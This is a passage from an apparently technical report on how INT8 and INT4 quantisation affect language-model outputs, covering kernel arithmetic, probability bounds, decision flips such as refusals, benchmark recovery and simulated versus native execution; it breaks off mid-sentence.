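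Turing chips can multiply INT4 by INT4, as Wu and colleagues noted, but this only helps if the activations are also 4-bit. W4A16 keeps activations at 16 bits, so it does not use the INT4 units on any GPU generation. *XFP* (2026), which presents a rival 4-bit format, uses MARLIN as its speed reference on Blackwell hardware, so even there a fast INT4 model expands its weights to 16 bits before multiplying.

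Software can convert a model to a format that the chip has no units to multiply. The conversion library in NVIDIA's *Model Quantization* (2026) supports FP4, FP8, INT8 and INT4, but a given card may not have units for all four. If the units are missing, an engine can fail to load the model, or it can expand the weights and multiply in a format the chip does support. It can expand them inside the multiplication kernel or in a separate step beforehand. *1-Bit Wonder* suggests that the separate step may be more efficient for large batches.

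Expanding the weights can also change the results. A W8A8 file with dynamic scales contains quantised weights but no activations. On a chip with INT8 units, the engine rounds the activations to 8 bits. A kernel that takes 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, such as later versions of MARLIN, leaves the activations at 16 bits. The final layer therefore receives different numbers on the two machines, even though the file is the same.

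## Theory: how a small numerical difference becomes a different answer

Rounding the weights and switching the kernel both slightly change the logits at the last layer. Whether a user then sees a different answer depends mostly on how close the scores of the top candidate tokens were and on how much more text the model writes.

### Floating-point sums depend on order

A floating-point format keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with their size. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so its values between 1 and 2 are 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart. Every addition rounds its result to the nearest available value, so when a kernel adds a small number to a large one, the large one may not change.

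*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, whose exact sum is 1.0043. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the step between 1 and the next number the format can represent, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again, because each is less than half a step. In 32-bit floating point (FP32), both orders give the same result for these numbers, but the order changes the last digit when adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

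Both orders are valid. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and then combines their partial totals, and kernel designers choose the split for speed. The best split varies with the chip. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) points out that it can also vary with the number of tokens in the batch. Many kernels limit the error by keeping the running total in FP32, but they still round the finished total to 16 bits for the next operation, and a tiny difference in that total can make it round to a neighbouring value.

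### Integer sums do not

Integer addition involves no rounding, so the order of addition cannot change the result unless the total overflows. INT8 codes from −127 to 127 give products of at most 127 × 127 = 16,129, and a 32-bit accumulator can hold totals up to 2,147,483,647. It can therefore add 133,144 products of the largest possible size without overflow, in any order and with any split into partial totals.

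The products in the earlier W8A8 example were 2,368, −1,792, 635 and −2,032, which add up to −821 in any order. A kernel that rounded each product and each partial total to BF16 would get −816 in the order given and −820 if −2,032 were moved to second place.

Two correct W8A8 kernels that receive the same codes must therefore return the same sum, so any difference between them must arise elsewhere. Kernels may multiply the sum by the two scales in different orders, which can change the last digit. The parts of the model that stay in floating point, such as softmax and the output layer, also compute sums that depend on the order of addition.

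Rounding the activations can then magnify a difference that began in one of those places. In the same example, the activation scale was 4/127, so the input 2 came to 63.5 steps, exactly on a rounding boundary, and rounded up to 64. If an earlier layer on another machine returns 1.999 instead, the code becomes 63, the integer sum changes from −821 to −793, and the layer's output changes from −0.285 to −0.275. Without activation rounding, the same change in the input would have moved the output by only 0.0003, about a thirtieth as much. Usually, though, the input is not near a boundary, so both machines pick the same code and the difference disappears.

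W4A16 has no exact integer sum, so the order of addition can affect every quantised layer directly.

### How far the probabilities can move

Wu and Xu prove limits on the effect of a logit difference that hold whatever caused it, so the limits cover rounded weights as well as a new kernel. Write $z$ for the logits in a reference configuration and $z + \varepsilon$ for the logits in another. Raising every logit by the same amount changes no probability, so the relevant quantity is the span of the difference, from the token that gained most to the token that gained least or lost most:

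$$\operatorname{span}(\varepsilon) = \max_v \varepsilon_v - \min_u \varepsilon_u$$

When software samples tokens at random, it first divides the logits by a setting called the temperature, $T$, and converts the results into probabilities. Low temperatures favour the leading token more strongly. Total variation (TV) measures how far two sets of probabilities differ: add up the absolute changes for all tokens and halve the sum. It equals the largest possible change in the probability of any event, such as the next token being one that opens a refusal. Wu and Xu show that

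$$\mathrm{TV} \le \tanh\left(\frac{\operatorname{span}(\varepsilon)}{4T}\right)$$

For small differences, the right-hand side is roughly the span divided by $4T$.

The condition is simpler for greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest logit. If the span is smaller than the margin, the top token cannot change, because another token would have to gain more than the margin on it to overtake it, and no token can gain more than the span on another.

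Suppose a model at temperature 1 has two plausible opening tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply. The refusal token leads by 0.4 logits, so its probability is $1/(1 + e^{-0.4})$, or 60%. If quantisation shifts the two logits by 0.6 relative to each other, in favour of complying, the refusal token falls 0.2 behind and its probability drops to 45%. The drop is 0.1485, just under the bound of tanh(0.15) = 0.1489. It would have equalled the bound if the refusal token had started 0.3 ahead, because the shift would then have left it 0.3 behind.

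The same shift does much less when the refusal token starts further ahead:

| Refusal token's lead | Chance of refusal before | Chance after a shift of 0.6 | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 45% | Changes |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | Stays the same |
| 4 | 98% | 97% | Stays the same |

In the first row, the shift lowers the refusal rate on this prompt by 15 points when sampling at temperature 1. Under greedy decoding (temperature 0), the model goes from always choosing the refusal token to never choosing it. Temperatures between 0 and 1 produce drops between these two. At 0.5, the chance of refusal falls from 69% to 40%.

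These limits are guaranteed to hold, but they are poor estimates of the actual change. In Wu and Xu's measurements, the average change in probability was about 7% of what a simpler version of the bound allowed. The span depends on the most extreme changes across a vocabulary of some 150,000 tokens, nearly all of which have almost no chance of being the next one.

### Dividing the difference by cause

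Moving a model from a test machine to a production server usually changes several things at once. Wu and Xu divide the total logit difference into four terms:

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{quant}} + \varepsilon_{\text{route}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sched}}$$

- $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ comes from replacing an operator, such as attention, with a mathematically equivalent implementation.
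- $\varepsilon_{\text{quant}}$ comes from changing the number format.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{route}}$ comes from changing the inference engine at the same precision.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{sched}}$ comes from changing the batch in which the prompt runs.

Only the precision term involves rounding the weights. The other three can arise with identical weights, including in an ordinary 16-bit model.

To measure the terms, an engineer changes one thing at a time and records the logits after each step. The terms then add up to the total by construction, but their sizes depend on the order of the steps. Wu and Xu found that replacing one attention implementation with another made almost no difference in FP32 and a large one in BF16. An engineer would therefore attribute much more of the total to the attention implementation if they replaced it after lowering the precision from FP32 to BF16 rather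 than before. The terms can also cancel, so two configurations may agree closely on a prompt even though each change moved the logits.

### Predicting which decisions flip

Predicting how often tokens really change takes an assumption about how margins move. The usual one treats the change in the margin as random noise from a bell curve centred on zero, with a typical size of $\sigma$. A decision with margin $m$ then flips with probability

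$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A tie flips half the time, a margin of one $\sigma$ flips 16% of the time and a margin of two $\sigma$ flips 2.3% of the time. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests this formula on reward models, which score candidate answers, and finds that between 89% and 100% of flips had margins below two $\sigma$ in all 30 combinations of model and quantiser. Near ties do behave like coin tosses. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports that about half of the choices with a margin below 0.1 changed in two W4A4 models of a kind that fills in many tokens at once.

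The number of bits affects $\sigma$. Under plain rounding, each bit removed doubles the rounding step and the typical error in a weight. *QuantiBias* (2026) gives the derivation. Going from 8 bits to 4 therefore multiplies the error by about 16. If the noise in the logits grew in proportion, a decision with a margin of eight $\sigma$ at INT8 would practically never flip there, but at INT4 its margin would be half a $\sigma$ and it would flip 31% of the time.

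*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) shows this pattern in a model answering multiple-choice questions. Llama.cpp's 8-bit format changed no answer to which the original model gave a probability above 66%. Its Q4_K_M format changed some answers with probabilities as high as 94%, but 90% of the changes were on the one-sixth of questions where the original model gave its answer a probability below 70%.

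The same reasoning gives an average flip rate over a whole text. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(0)\;\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the density of margins close to zero and $\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$ is the average size of the shift in the margin. Suppose that 10% of positions fall within each unit of margin near zero and that the average shift is 0.2. About 2% of positions then have a margin small enough to flip, and half of the shifts go the harmless way and widen the margin, so 1% of top tokens change. The formula assumes that shifts are small, equally likely in both directions and unrelated to the size of the margin.

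Almeida Felicio tested how closely changes in probabilities match flips, or changes in the top token, in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. Most of the compression was simulated. Each copy read the same text as the original, so one changed token could not affect the next comparison. The flip rate was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05, so a model whose probabilities move by 3% on average changes about 3% of its top tokens. For two models added later, the ratio fell below one on computer code.

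The noise model is less accurate for some safety-relevant decisions. Razan and Shivam (2026), in *A first-order theory of decision flips under post-training quantization*, compared random weight noise with real 4-bit rounding error, using the margin of the first token in each reply. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, reported that the noise model predicted too few flips. It was better at identifying which refusals were at risk, because the refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model. *The Vulnerability Window* also found that the noise model predicted too few flips when language models acted as judges and wrote out a verdict. For one 3-billion-parameter model at INT4, the formula predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would flip, but 37.6% did. Many of these flips had margins of three to five $\sigma$,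 where the bell curve predicts almost none.

A likely reason is that rounding error is fixed once the file exists. The same errors affect every prompt, so they can push a whole class of similar decisions in one direction. These pushes may cancel out over ordinary text, where Almeida Felicio found that margins shrank in 50.4% of close cases and grew in the rest. Refusals are a much narrower class, and in Kaya's tests the real rounding error shifted refusal behaviour in two models, while random errors of the same size had an average effect near zero. Kaya also cites a study of 16 models by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), which concluded that quantisation shrinks margins and does not simply add noise. Shrinking a margin cannot reverse a decision by itself, but it makes the decision easier for other disturbances to reverse.

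### How changes build up over a long answer

Once one token differs, the two answers can move further apart at every later step. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two BF16 runs of the same weights favoured different tokens. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The logit margin in the first run was about 0.125, which can be a single rounding step, since Almeida Felicio puts the spacing of BF16 logits at 0.0625 to 0.25. With spacing that coarse, the top two tokens tie exactly at about 1% of steps in a typical case.

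If each step has a probability $p$ of producing a different token and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one change in $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.1%, the chance of at least one difference is about 10% for a 100-token reply, 63% for 1,000 tokens and over 99% for 5,000. Even a small per-token rate is therefore enough to change most long answers somewhere.

Independence is a rough assumption because the risk is concentrated at close calls. If two steps out of 1,000 each have a 50% chance of changing and the rest have none, the average is still 0.1% per step, but the chance that the answer changes rises to 75%. Differences between prompts can lower the chance instead. If half of all answers contain no close calls and the other half have a rate of 0.2% per step, only 43% of answers change. A fixed rounding error also acts on every step, so it may repeatedly shift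 the model slightly towards the same wording. After the first change, the two answers no longer have matching steps to compare, so the formula describes only when they first diverge, not how different they become.

A changed token does not always change a test's verdict. "I can't help with that" and "I cannot help with that" are both refusals. Kaya compared 8-bit versions of three small chat models with their 16-bit originals on harmful requests, after supplying the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. Depending on the model, 7% to 35% of replies matched the original token for token, while the judged label changed on only 3% to 10% of prompts. Some labels changed from refusal to compliance and others changed the other way, so the overall rate of harmful replies hardly changed. In both models checked, 100 replies regenerated from the same 16-bit weights were identical, so the kernels did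 not cause the differences. If every reply had run to the 128-token limit, 7% identical replies would imply a change rate of about 2% per token, 20 times the figure used above.

The position of the change also matters. Kaya notes that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply, so a near-tie between tokens there can decide the verdict, while a different word 600 tokens into a refusal rarely does. For a test that only measures whether the model refused, the 63% figure greatly overstates the risk. It is more relevant to long calculations and chains of reasoning, where a later step can depend on any earlier one. *Exact on Paper* (2026), which switches serving features on and off within one engine, finds that when the model has to write out its answer, output length predicts changed grades about as well as the margin does.

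## How much capability INT8 and INT4 models keep

Well-made INT8 and INT4 models lose little accuracy overall, although quantisation can change many individual answers. Most large models score within about 3% of the 16-bit original. The main exceptions are larger losses in very small models, on long reasoning problems and in models with 4-bit activations.

### Llama 3.1 in three formats

Kurtić and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with more than 500,000 evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They compared the BF16 originals with FP8 and INT8 versions (both W8A8) and an INT4 version (W4A16). These models date from 2024, so the results are a better guide to the formats than to the models people run in 2026.

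Much of the testing used two editions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The first edition includes MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and several tests of common sense. The second is harder, with competition mathematics, graduate-level science and multi-step reasoning. Recovery is the quantised model's score as a percentage of the BF16 score:

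| Model | Leaderboard edition | BF16 score | FP8 recovery | INT8 recovery | INT4 recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | First | 74.1 | 99.3% | 100.3% | 98.7% |
| 8B | Second | 27.6 | 101.2% | 101.5% | 96.1% |
| 70B | First | 84.4 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 70B | Second | 41.7 | 100.0% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| 405B | First | 86.8 | 100.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| 405B | Second | 48.7 | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |

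Kurtić and colleagues tuned their quantisation settings on the first edition and kept the second as a check, so the second is the better guide to unfamiliar tasks. Average recovery on the second edition, across the three model sizes, was 99.0% for INT8 and 97.5% for INT4. That gap comes entirely from the 8B model. At 70B and 405B, INT4 scored slightly higher than INT8, even though its weights have half as many bits. The team thinks this is likely because the INT8 version also rounds the activations.

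Recovery is a poor measure when the original model can barely do the task. The second edition subtracts the score expected from random guessing, which leaves the original 8B model with 3.7 points on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. The FP8 version scored 5.7, so its recovery was 156%.

Open-ended tasks gave similar results. On two sets of programming problems, the 8-bit formats kept 99.9% of the BF16 score and INT4 kept 98.9%. On RULER, which tests recall and reasoning over texts of up to 128,000 tokens, all formats kept about 98% or more. The team lacked the resources to run the 405B model on this test. On Arena-Hard, where another language model judges answers to 500 difficult prompts, the 8B model scored 25.8 in BF16, 27.2 in INT8 and 24.0 in INT4, each with a margin of error of about two points.

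The wording of the answers changed much more than the scores. Kurtić and colleagues compared each quantised model's answers with the original's under greedy decoding, using ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1. ROUGE-1 was 0.58 for the 8B model in INT4 and about 0.7 for the larger models, while a measure of similarity in meaning stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. Different kernels, rather than rounding, may have caused some of the change in wording. The comparison did not include a BF16 run on a second set of kernels, which would have measured that effect separately.

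In earlier work, Lee and colleagues (2024) reported that the 405B model scored 10 points lower in INT8 than in FP8 on the second edition of the leaderboard. Kurtić and colleagues measured a gap of 0.7 points and attribute the smaller gap to better tuning. Most of them work at Red Hat, which publishes quantised models, and one helped to invent GPTQ, the method they used. Their figures therefore show what a skilled team can achieve, and a model quantised with default settings may do worse.

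### Which format suited which workload

Kurtić and colleagues also timed the models on vLLM in seven kinds of task, from code completion to summarisation. As reported earlier, INT4 was cheapest for one request at a time and the 8-bit formats usually handled the most traffic. The 8B model on an A6000, a workstation card, shows how the task affects the choice:

| Task | Measure | BF16 | INT8 | INT4 |
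|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion, one request at a time | Seconds per request | 24.5 | 15.9 | 9.7 |
| Code completion, many requests | Requests per second | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Summarisation, many requests | Requests per second | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Code completion has a short prompt (256 tokens) and a long output (1,024 tokens), which favours smaller weights. Summarisation has a long prompt (4,096 tokens) and a short output (512 tokens), which favours INT8's faster arithmetic.

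Because INT4 uses less memory, the 405B model ran on four A100 or H100 cards instead of the 16 needed for BF16, and the cost per request fell by a factor of five to six. INT4 also kept up with the 8-bit formats under heavy traffic in some set-ups, such as the 70B model on four A6000 cards.

### Results on newer models

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Luv Verma compares the BF16 version of Qwen3-14B with a 4-bit AWQ version on vLLM. The AWQ version scored 0.70 points lower on MMLU, 0.61 higher on GSM8K and 3.04 lower on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. The drop in coding did not recur with Mistral-7B, whose AWQ version scored higher than the original on all three tests, by 4.9, 2.6 and 3.0 points.

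A second set of results for Qwen3-14B points the other way on two of the three tests. Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't*, collected public scores for models of 9 to 20 billion parameters, including those that Tencent's AngelSlim project published for an AWQ version:

| Test | Change under AWQ, Verma | Change under AWQ, AngelSlim |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.70 | −1.22 |
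| GSM8K | +0.61 | −4.17 |
| HumanEval | −3.04 | +6.10 |

The two files may differ, since Verma did not keep the exact revision or the calibration data, and the testing procedures certainly differed. In BF16, the same model scored 87.8% on HumanEval in Verma's set-up and 55.5% in AngelSlim's. Its BF16 scores on GSM8K range from 67.6% to 94.3% across Verma's test and the results that Kadvani and colleagues collected. These gaps are several times larger than any change in the table.

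Scoring rules alone can produce gaps of this size. Verma applied three rules for extracting the final number to the same set of GSM8K answers from Qwen3-8B. Accuracy was 90.4%, 87.9% or 54.6%, depending on the rule. A quantised model's score therefore means little unless it is compared with a 16-bit score produced by the same procedure.

Across all the models that Kadvani and colleagues compiled, 8-bit versions stayed within 0.77 points of BF16 on the full MMLU test. INT4 versions lost 0.43 to 1.43 points on the same test, and up to about four points on GSM8K.

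*Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, 2026) is the test closest to current use. It compares llama.cpp versions of a model released in August 2026. The BF16 file is 55 GB and the 4-bit Q4_K_M file is 17 GB. The 4-bit version matched BF16 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming and system tasks done in a command line, and stayed close to it on GPQA and on IFBench, a test of following instructions. A 2-bit version did somewhat worse on Terminal-Bench, and a 1-bit version scored roughly at chance on GPQA.

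Migdał's BF16 scores agreed with the developer's published ones, which is good evidence that the tests worked properly. He did not run the 8-bit version on Terminal-Bench and assumed it would fall between the other two. The publisher of the quantised files replaced them on 19 August 2026, so nobody can download the exact versions used in most of the tests. *QDA* (2026), which presents a new quantisation method, reports a similar result for the same model on a different set of tests, with a W4A16 version scoring 0.3 points above BF16.

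### Reasoning models on Ascend chips

Luo and colleagues tested four models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Three were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they learned to reason from its outputs, and the fourth is QwQ-32B. The table gives the change in points from BF16, averaged over five tests of mathematics, science and coding. KV8 and KV4 mean an 8-bit and a 4-bit key-value cache.

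| Model | BF16 average | AWQ, W4A16 | GPTQ, W4A16 | SmoothQuant, W8A8KV8 | FlatQuant, W8A8KV8 | FlatQuant, W4A4KV4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | 50.9 | −4.4 | −3.7 | −7.6 | −5.2 | −39.4 |
| Distilled 7B | 62.9 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −25.8 |
| Distilled 14B | 71.1 | −1.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −0.5 | −39.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 77.8 | +0.8 | −1.0 | +2.1 | −0.2 | −13.0 |

The changes in the QwQ-32B row are relative to a BF16 average of 77.76, the mean of the five scores Luo and colleagues list. They print the average as 81.29, which would make every quantised version appear to lose about 3.5 points more.

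In models with 7 billion or more parameters, INT8 and weight-only INT4 both score within about two points of the original. Both clearly damage the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the 8-bit versions more than the 4-bit ones. That model solved 32 of 120 competition problems in BF16, 16 with 8-bit SmoothQuant, and 25 and 23 with 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. Weight precision alone is therefore not enough to rank these formats. The 8-bit versions also round the activations and the cache, which the W4A16 versions leave at 16 bits.

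W4A4KV4 failed badly in all three distilled models, which sometimes repeated themselves endlessly without producing the token that ends an answer. On a simpler set of question-answering tests, Llama 3 8B with the same FlatQuant settings lost 2.0 points on another accelerator and 44.0 on the Ascend chip, so the use of four bits alone does not explain the failures. After extensive tuning, the Ascend loss fell to 6.0 points.

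FlatQuant learns its scales and transformations through repeated small adjustments, and on Ascend the error in some layers kept swinging up and down without settling. All of these results come from simulated quantisation, which did not use a 4-bit kernel. The chip's ordinary floating-point arithmetic seems to have affected how well the conversion worked. If so, the same method can produce a good model on one chip and a broken one on another.

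### Answers that change while the average holds

If a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly before and after quantisation, the two sets of 75 may be identical or may differ by as many as 25 questions. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose a measure called correctness agreement (CA), the share of questions that both versions answer correctly. If the two accuracies are $A_0$ and $A_q$, then

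$$\max(0,\; A_0 + A_q - 1) \;\le\; \mathrm{CA} \;\le\; \min(A_0, A_q)$$

With both accuracies at 60%, agreement can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The share of questions that changed between right and wrong follows directly:

$$\text{changed} = A_0 + A_q - 2\,\mathrm{CA}$$

Rababah and colleagues converted four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to llama.cpp formats between 8 and 2 bits. Their main example is Vicuna-7B on Winogrande, a test in which the model picks which of two words a sentence refers to. The original and a 6-bit version both scored 52%, but they both answered correctly on only 29.4% of the questions. This means the result changed on about 45% of the questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong.

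This example makes quantisation look worse than it is. Winogrande has two options per question, so 52% is barely better than chance. Two independent guessers with that accuracy would both be right on 27% of questions and would give different answers on 50%. The original model was close to guessing, so almost any disturbance could change its answers.

The paper also overstates its general flip rate. Its highest agreement, the share of questions both versions got right, is 68.2%, for Mistral-7B at 6 bits on ARC, a set of school science questions. Rababah and colleagues count the other 31.8% as flipped decisions, but that includes questions both versions got wrong. Accuracy fell from 80.8% to 71.0%, so 12.6% of questions went from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, a total of 15.4%.

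Even 15.4% may overestimate the effect of rounding. Mistral-7B's accuracy on ARC fell from 80.8% in the original to 71.0% in the 8-bit version, but was 71.2% in Q4_K, a 4-bit format with a much larger rounding error. Vicuna-7B's accuracy rose by 10.5 points between the original and the 8-bit version. The most likely explanation is that the originals and the llama.cpp versions went through different testing procedures, so the comparison changed both the number format and the test.

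In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested simulated quantised copies of Qwen3-0.6B on 8,398 multiple-choice questions and found that many answers changed well before average accuracy did. The 8-bit copy scored 49.5% against the original's 49.6%, a net difference of about eight questions, but it answered about 420 questions (5.0%) differently. The 6-bit copy scored 49.8% and disagreed with the 8-bit copy on 15.8% of questions. At 4 bits, accuracy fell to 36.8% and half of the answers differed.

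Khan and T used a very small model and plain rounding, so the exact rates will not carry over to large models. Their figures also count wrong answers that change to other wrong answers, so they do not match CA.

### Sample sizes and repeated runs

Verma's loss of 3.04 points on HumanEval is five problems out of 164, from 144 solved to 139. To judge such differences, Kadvani and colleagues calculate the standard error, the typical amount by which a score would vary if the test had used a different sample of similar questions. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions it is

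$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At the collected BF16 scores, one standard error is about 3.9 points on HumanEval, roughly one on GSM8K and less than 0.4 on the full MMLU. The HumanEval changes range from −3.05 to +6.10 points, and none is large enough to establish that one format is better than another. The losses of about four points on GSM8K are the clearest real losses in the collection, at more than three standard errors.

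Both versions answer the same questions, so a more sensitive method is to compare them question by question. If quantisation turns $b$ right answers wrong and $c$ wrong answers right, out of $n$, the score changes by $(c - b)/n$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b + c}/n$. Verma reports an MMLU loss of seven questions out of 1,000 but doesn't give $b$ or $c$. If they add up to 50, the standard error is also about seven questions, so the loss could easily be chance.

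The HumanEval evidence would be strongest if quantisation had broken five problems and fixed none. Even then, if breaking and fixing were equally likely, all five changes would go the same way one time in 16. The evidence would be weaker if more problems had changed in both directions.

Paired counts can also show losses that don't appear in totals. *Compress and Forget* (2026) tested whether models recall the latest value of something after reading several outdated ones. A comparison of totals found no significant effect of INT8 in any of three models, but a paired test on the same answers found small but significant losses in two of them, Mistral and Phi.

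Scores for reasoning models also vary at random, because testers usually sample the answers. Kurtić and colleagues therefore generated 20 answers to each question, but their margins on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition were still four to nine points. Luo and colleagues report two BF16 results for the distilled 7B model on the same 120 competition problems, with 58 solved in one and 51 in the other. That gap is about as large as the losses they report there for INT8 and INT4.

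Agentic tests are also small. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so a 70% pass rate has a standard error of almost five points. Migdał's result makes a collapse at 4 bits very unlikely, but a loss of three or four points could easily go undetected.

### Calibration data and simulated runs

Calibration data is another source of variation. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that INT8 image-recognition models that kept their accuracy still differed from the original in 2.4% to 4.1% of their decisions. Two INT8 versions calibrated on different samples of 256 images disagreed with each other about as often. The result of testing one file therefore depends partly on which calibration sample was used. Calibration data can also overlap with the test. Kadvani and colleagues found that the makers of an AWQ version of Gemma 3 12B had calibrated it on 30 questions from the same MMLU subject they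 then used to score it.

The studies also differ in whether they ran real quantised models or simulated them. Verma and Migdał ran real 4-bit files on vLLM and llama.cpp, the engines that people deploy. Khan and T simulated all their formats, and Luo and colleagues did the same for the results above. Kurtić and colleagues chose formats that vLLM has kernels for, but do not state outright which engine produced their accuracy scores.

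Simulation matches W4A16 more closely than W8A8, because W4A16 still multiplies in 16 bits. Native tests are better evidence of what users get, but both the kernel and the weights change in them, so they don't show which one caused a drop in score.

### INT8 compared with INT4

INT8 usually keeps slightly more capability than W4A16. For models of about 7 billion parameters or more, careful INT8 conversion typically lowers benchmark scores by 0–3%, and careful W4A16 conversion lowers them by about the same amount or one to two points more. W4A16 can also lose less than INT8, as it did for the larger Llama models. These findings don't apply to W4A4, which Luo and colleagues could not make reliable for long reasoning.

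Model size affects INT4 more than INT8. In Kurtić and colleagues' tests of distilled reasoning models, INT4 recovered 99.5% at 32 billion parameters, 98.3% at 7 billion and 93.5% at 1.5 billion, while INT8 recovered 99.6%, 100.7% and 96.9% at the same sizes. *Linger and Lose* (2026) measured how many facts models of 25 million parameters could store. The INT8 versions stayed close to the 16-bit originals, but the INT4 versions stored only about a tenth as many facts as the INT8 versions. At that size, the more sophisticated conversion methods GPTQ and AWQ did no better than plain rounding.

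In larger models, the quantisation method can matter a great deal, particularly when both weights and activations lose precision. *QDA* reports that Qwen3.5-9B lost 17 to 18 points at W4A8 (4-bit weights and 8-bit activations) with default GPTQ or AWQ. That paper promotes a rival method, but Kurtić and colleagues' correction of the earlier INT8 result also shows that settings alone can change scores by several points.

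INT4 quantisation lowers scores more on hard reasoning than on general knowledge. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that INT4 versions of Qwen3 and Phi-4 changed little on general tests but lost more on reasoning tests. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost less than four points on most reasoning tests, while the 4-billion-parameter version dropped sharply on a 2025 mathematics competition. General benchmarks can also miss narrower weaknesses. In *Compress and Forget*, INT4 lowered overall accuracy by only 1.1 to 2.4 points, but the loss was much larger on questions that required telling the current value from many outdated ones.

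## Simulated precision compared with native execution

Many published accuracy figures for quantised models come from simulation, which rounds the numbers but still multiplies them in ordinary floating point. Three studies from 2026 compared such simulations with real low-precision arithmetic. Average scores agreed closely when both quantised the same values in the same way. Errors are much larger when the simulation performs a different computation from the deployed system.

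### Why researchers simulate

Researchers can measure the accuracy of some formats only in simulation, because no current chip can run them. *Gradient-Guided Hardware-Native MixFP4* (Chen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compares several 4-bit formats for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Two of them, IF4 and MixFP4, choose between two sets of 4-bit values for every 16 numbers, and no current chip instruction can switch that often.

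In other cases a chip could run the format, but someone would have to write the kernel. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, study integer formats for zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove that it ran a model correctly without revealing the weights. They simulated unusual widths such as INT12 to avoid writing an integer kernel for each one. On Huawei's Ascend chips, Luo and colleagues also used simulation to separate the effect of the quantisation method from the effects of kernel engineering. Some methods also learn their scales through many small adjustments, which requires floating-point values that can change gradually.

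Large surveys also rely on simulation. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) applied 16 quantisation methods to ten vision-language models, which match images with text. They made about 8,640 quantised versions at W8A8, W6A8 and W4A8, and ran more than 700,000 evaluations. The quantisation is simulated unless they state otherwise, which they list as a limitation because performance in deployment may vary with the hardware and the quantisation framework.

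Simulation saves engineering work but not memory or time, because the program holds the rounded weights in 16 bits and adds rounding steps to every layer. Chen and colleagues could not fit a simulation of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 on one 96 GB card. Luo and colleagues ran five reasoning tests, which took 13.6 hours in simulation, 6.8 hours on native INT8 kernels and 4.3 hours in BF16.

### What a simulation can leave out

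A simulation covers only the steps that its author chose to round. It can differ from the served model in at least five places:

- Activations: a simulation that rounds only the weights describes W4A16 but not W8A8. The choice of scale matters as well. The published code for IF4 uses one activation scale for a whole matrix, whereas Chen and colleagues gave each token its own, so that no token's rounding depends on the others.
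- Attention and the key-value cache: Yoon and colleagues leave the attention multiplications in floating point. Luo and colleagues store the cache in 8 bits. If an engine uses an 8-bit cache, a simulation with a 16-bit cache misses that source of error.
- The accumulator: a floating-point simulation does not overflow where an integer accumulator would. A 32-bit accumulator can hold two products of the largest 16-bit codes but not three, and a simulation of W16A16 would give no sign of the problem. INT8 products leave far more room, as calculated earlier, so this matters mainly for wider codes or narrower accumulators.
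- Fused operations: engines often combine several steps in one kernel, so that intermediate results never go back to memory. Luo and colleagues' native pipeline has a single kernel for an addition, a softmax and a dropout step. A simulation that performs these separately may round after each one.
- Layers that fall back to another format: Blackwell's 4-bit instructions read 64 inputs at a time. Every quantised layer in Chen and colleagues' six models has a multiple of 64 inputs, so all of them could run in 4 bits. If a layer had some other size, an engine might run it in 16 bits, and a simulation that rounded it would overstate the damage.

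### Quantisation error and simulation error

Yoon and colleagues measured separately how much error comes from quantising a layer and how much comes from simulating the quantised layer. Let $Q_X$ and $Q_W$ be the integer codes for the activations and weights, and $s_x$ and $s_w$ their scales. The integer path multiplies the codes first and applies the scales afterwards, while the simulation applies the scales first:

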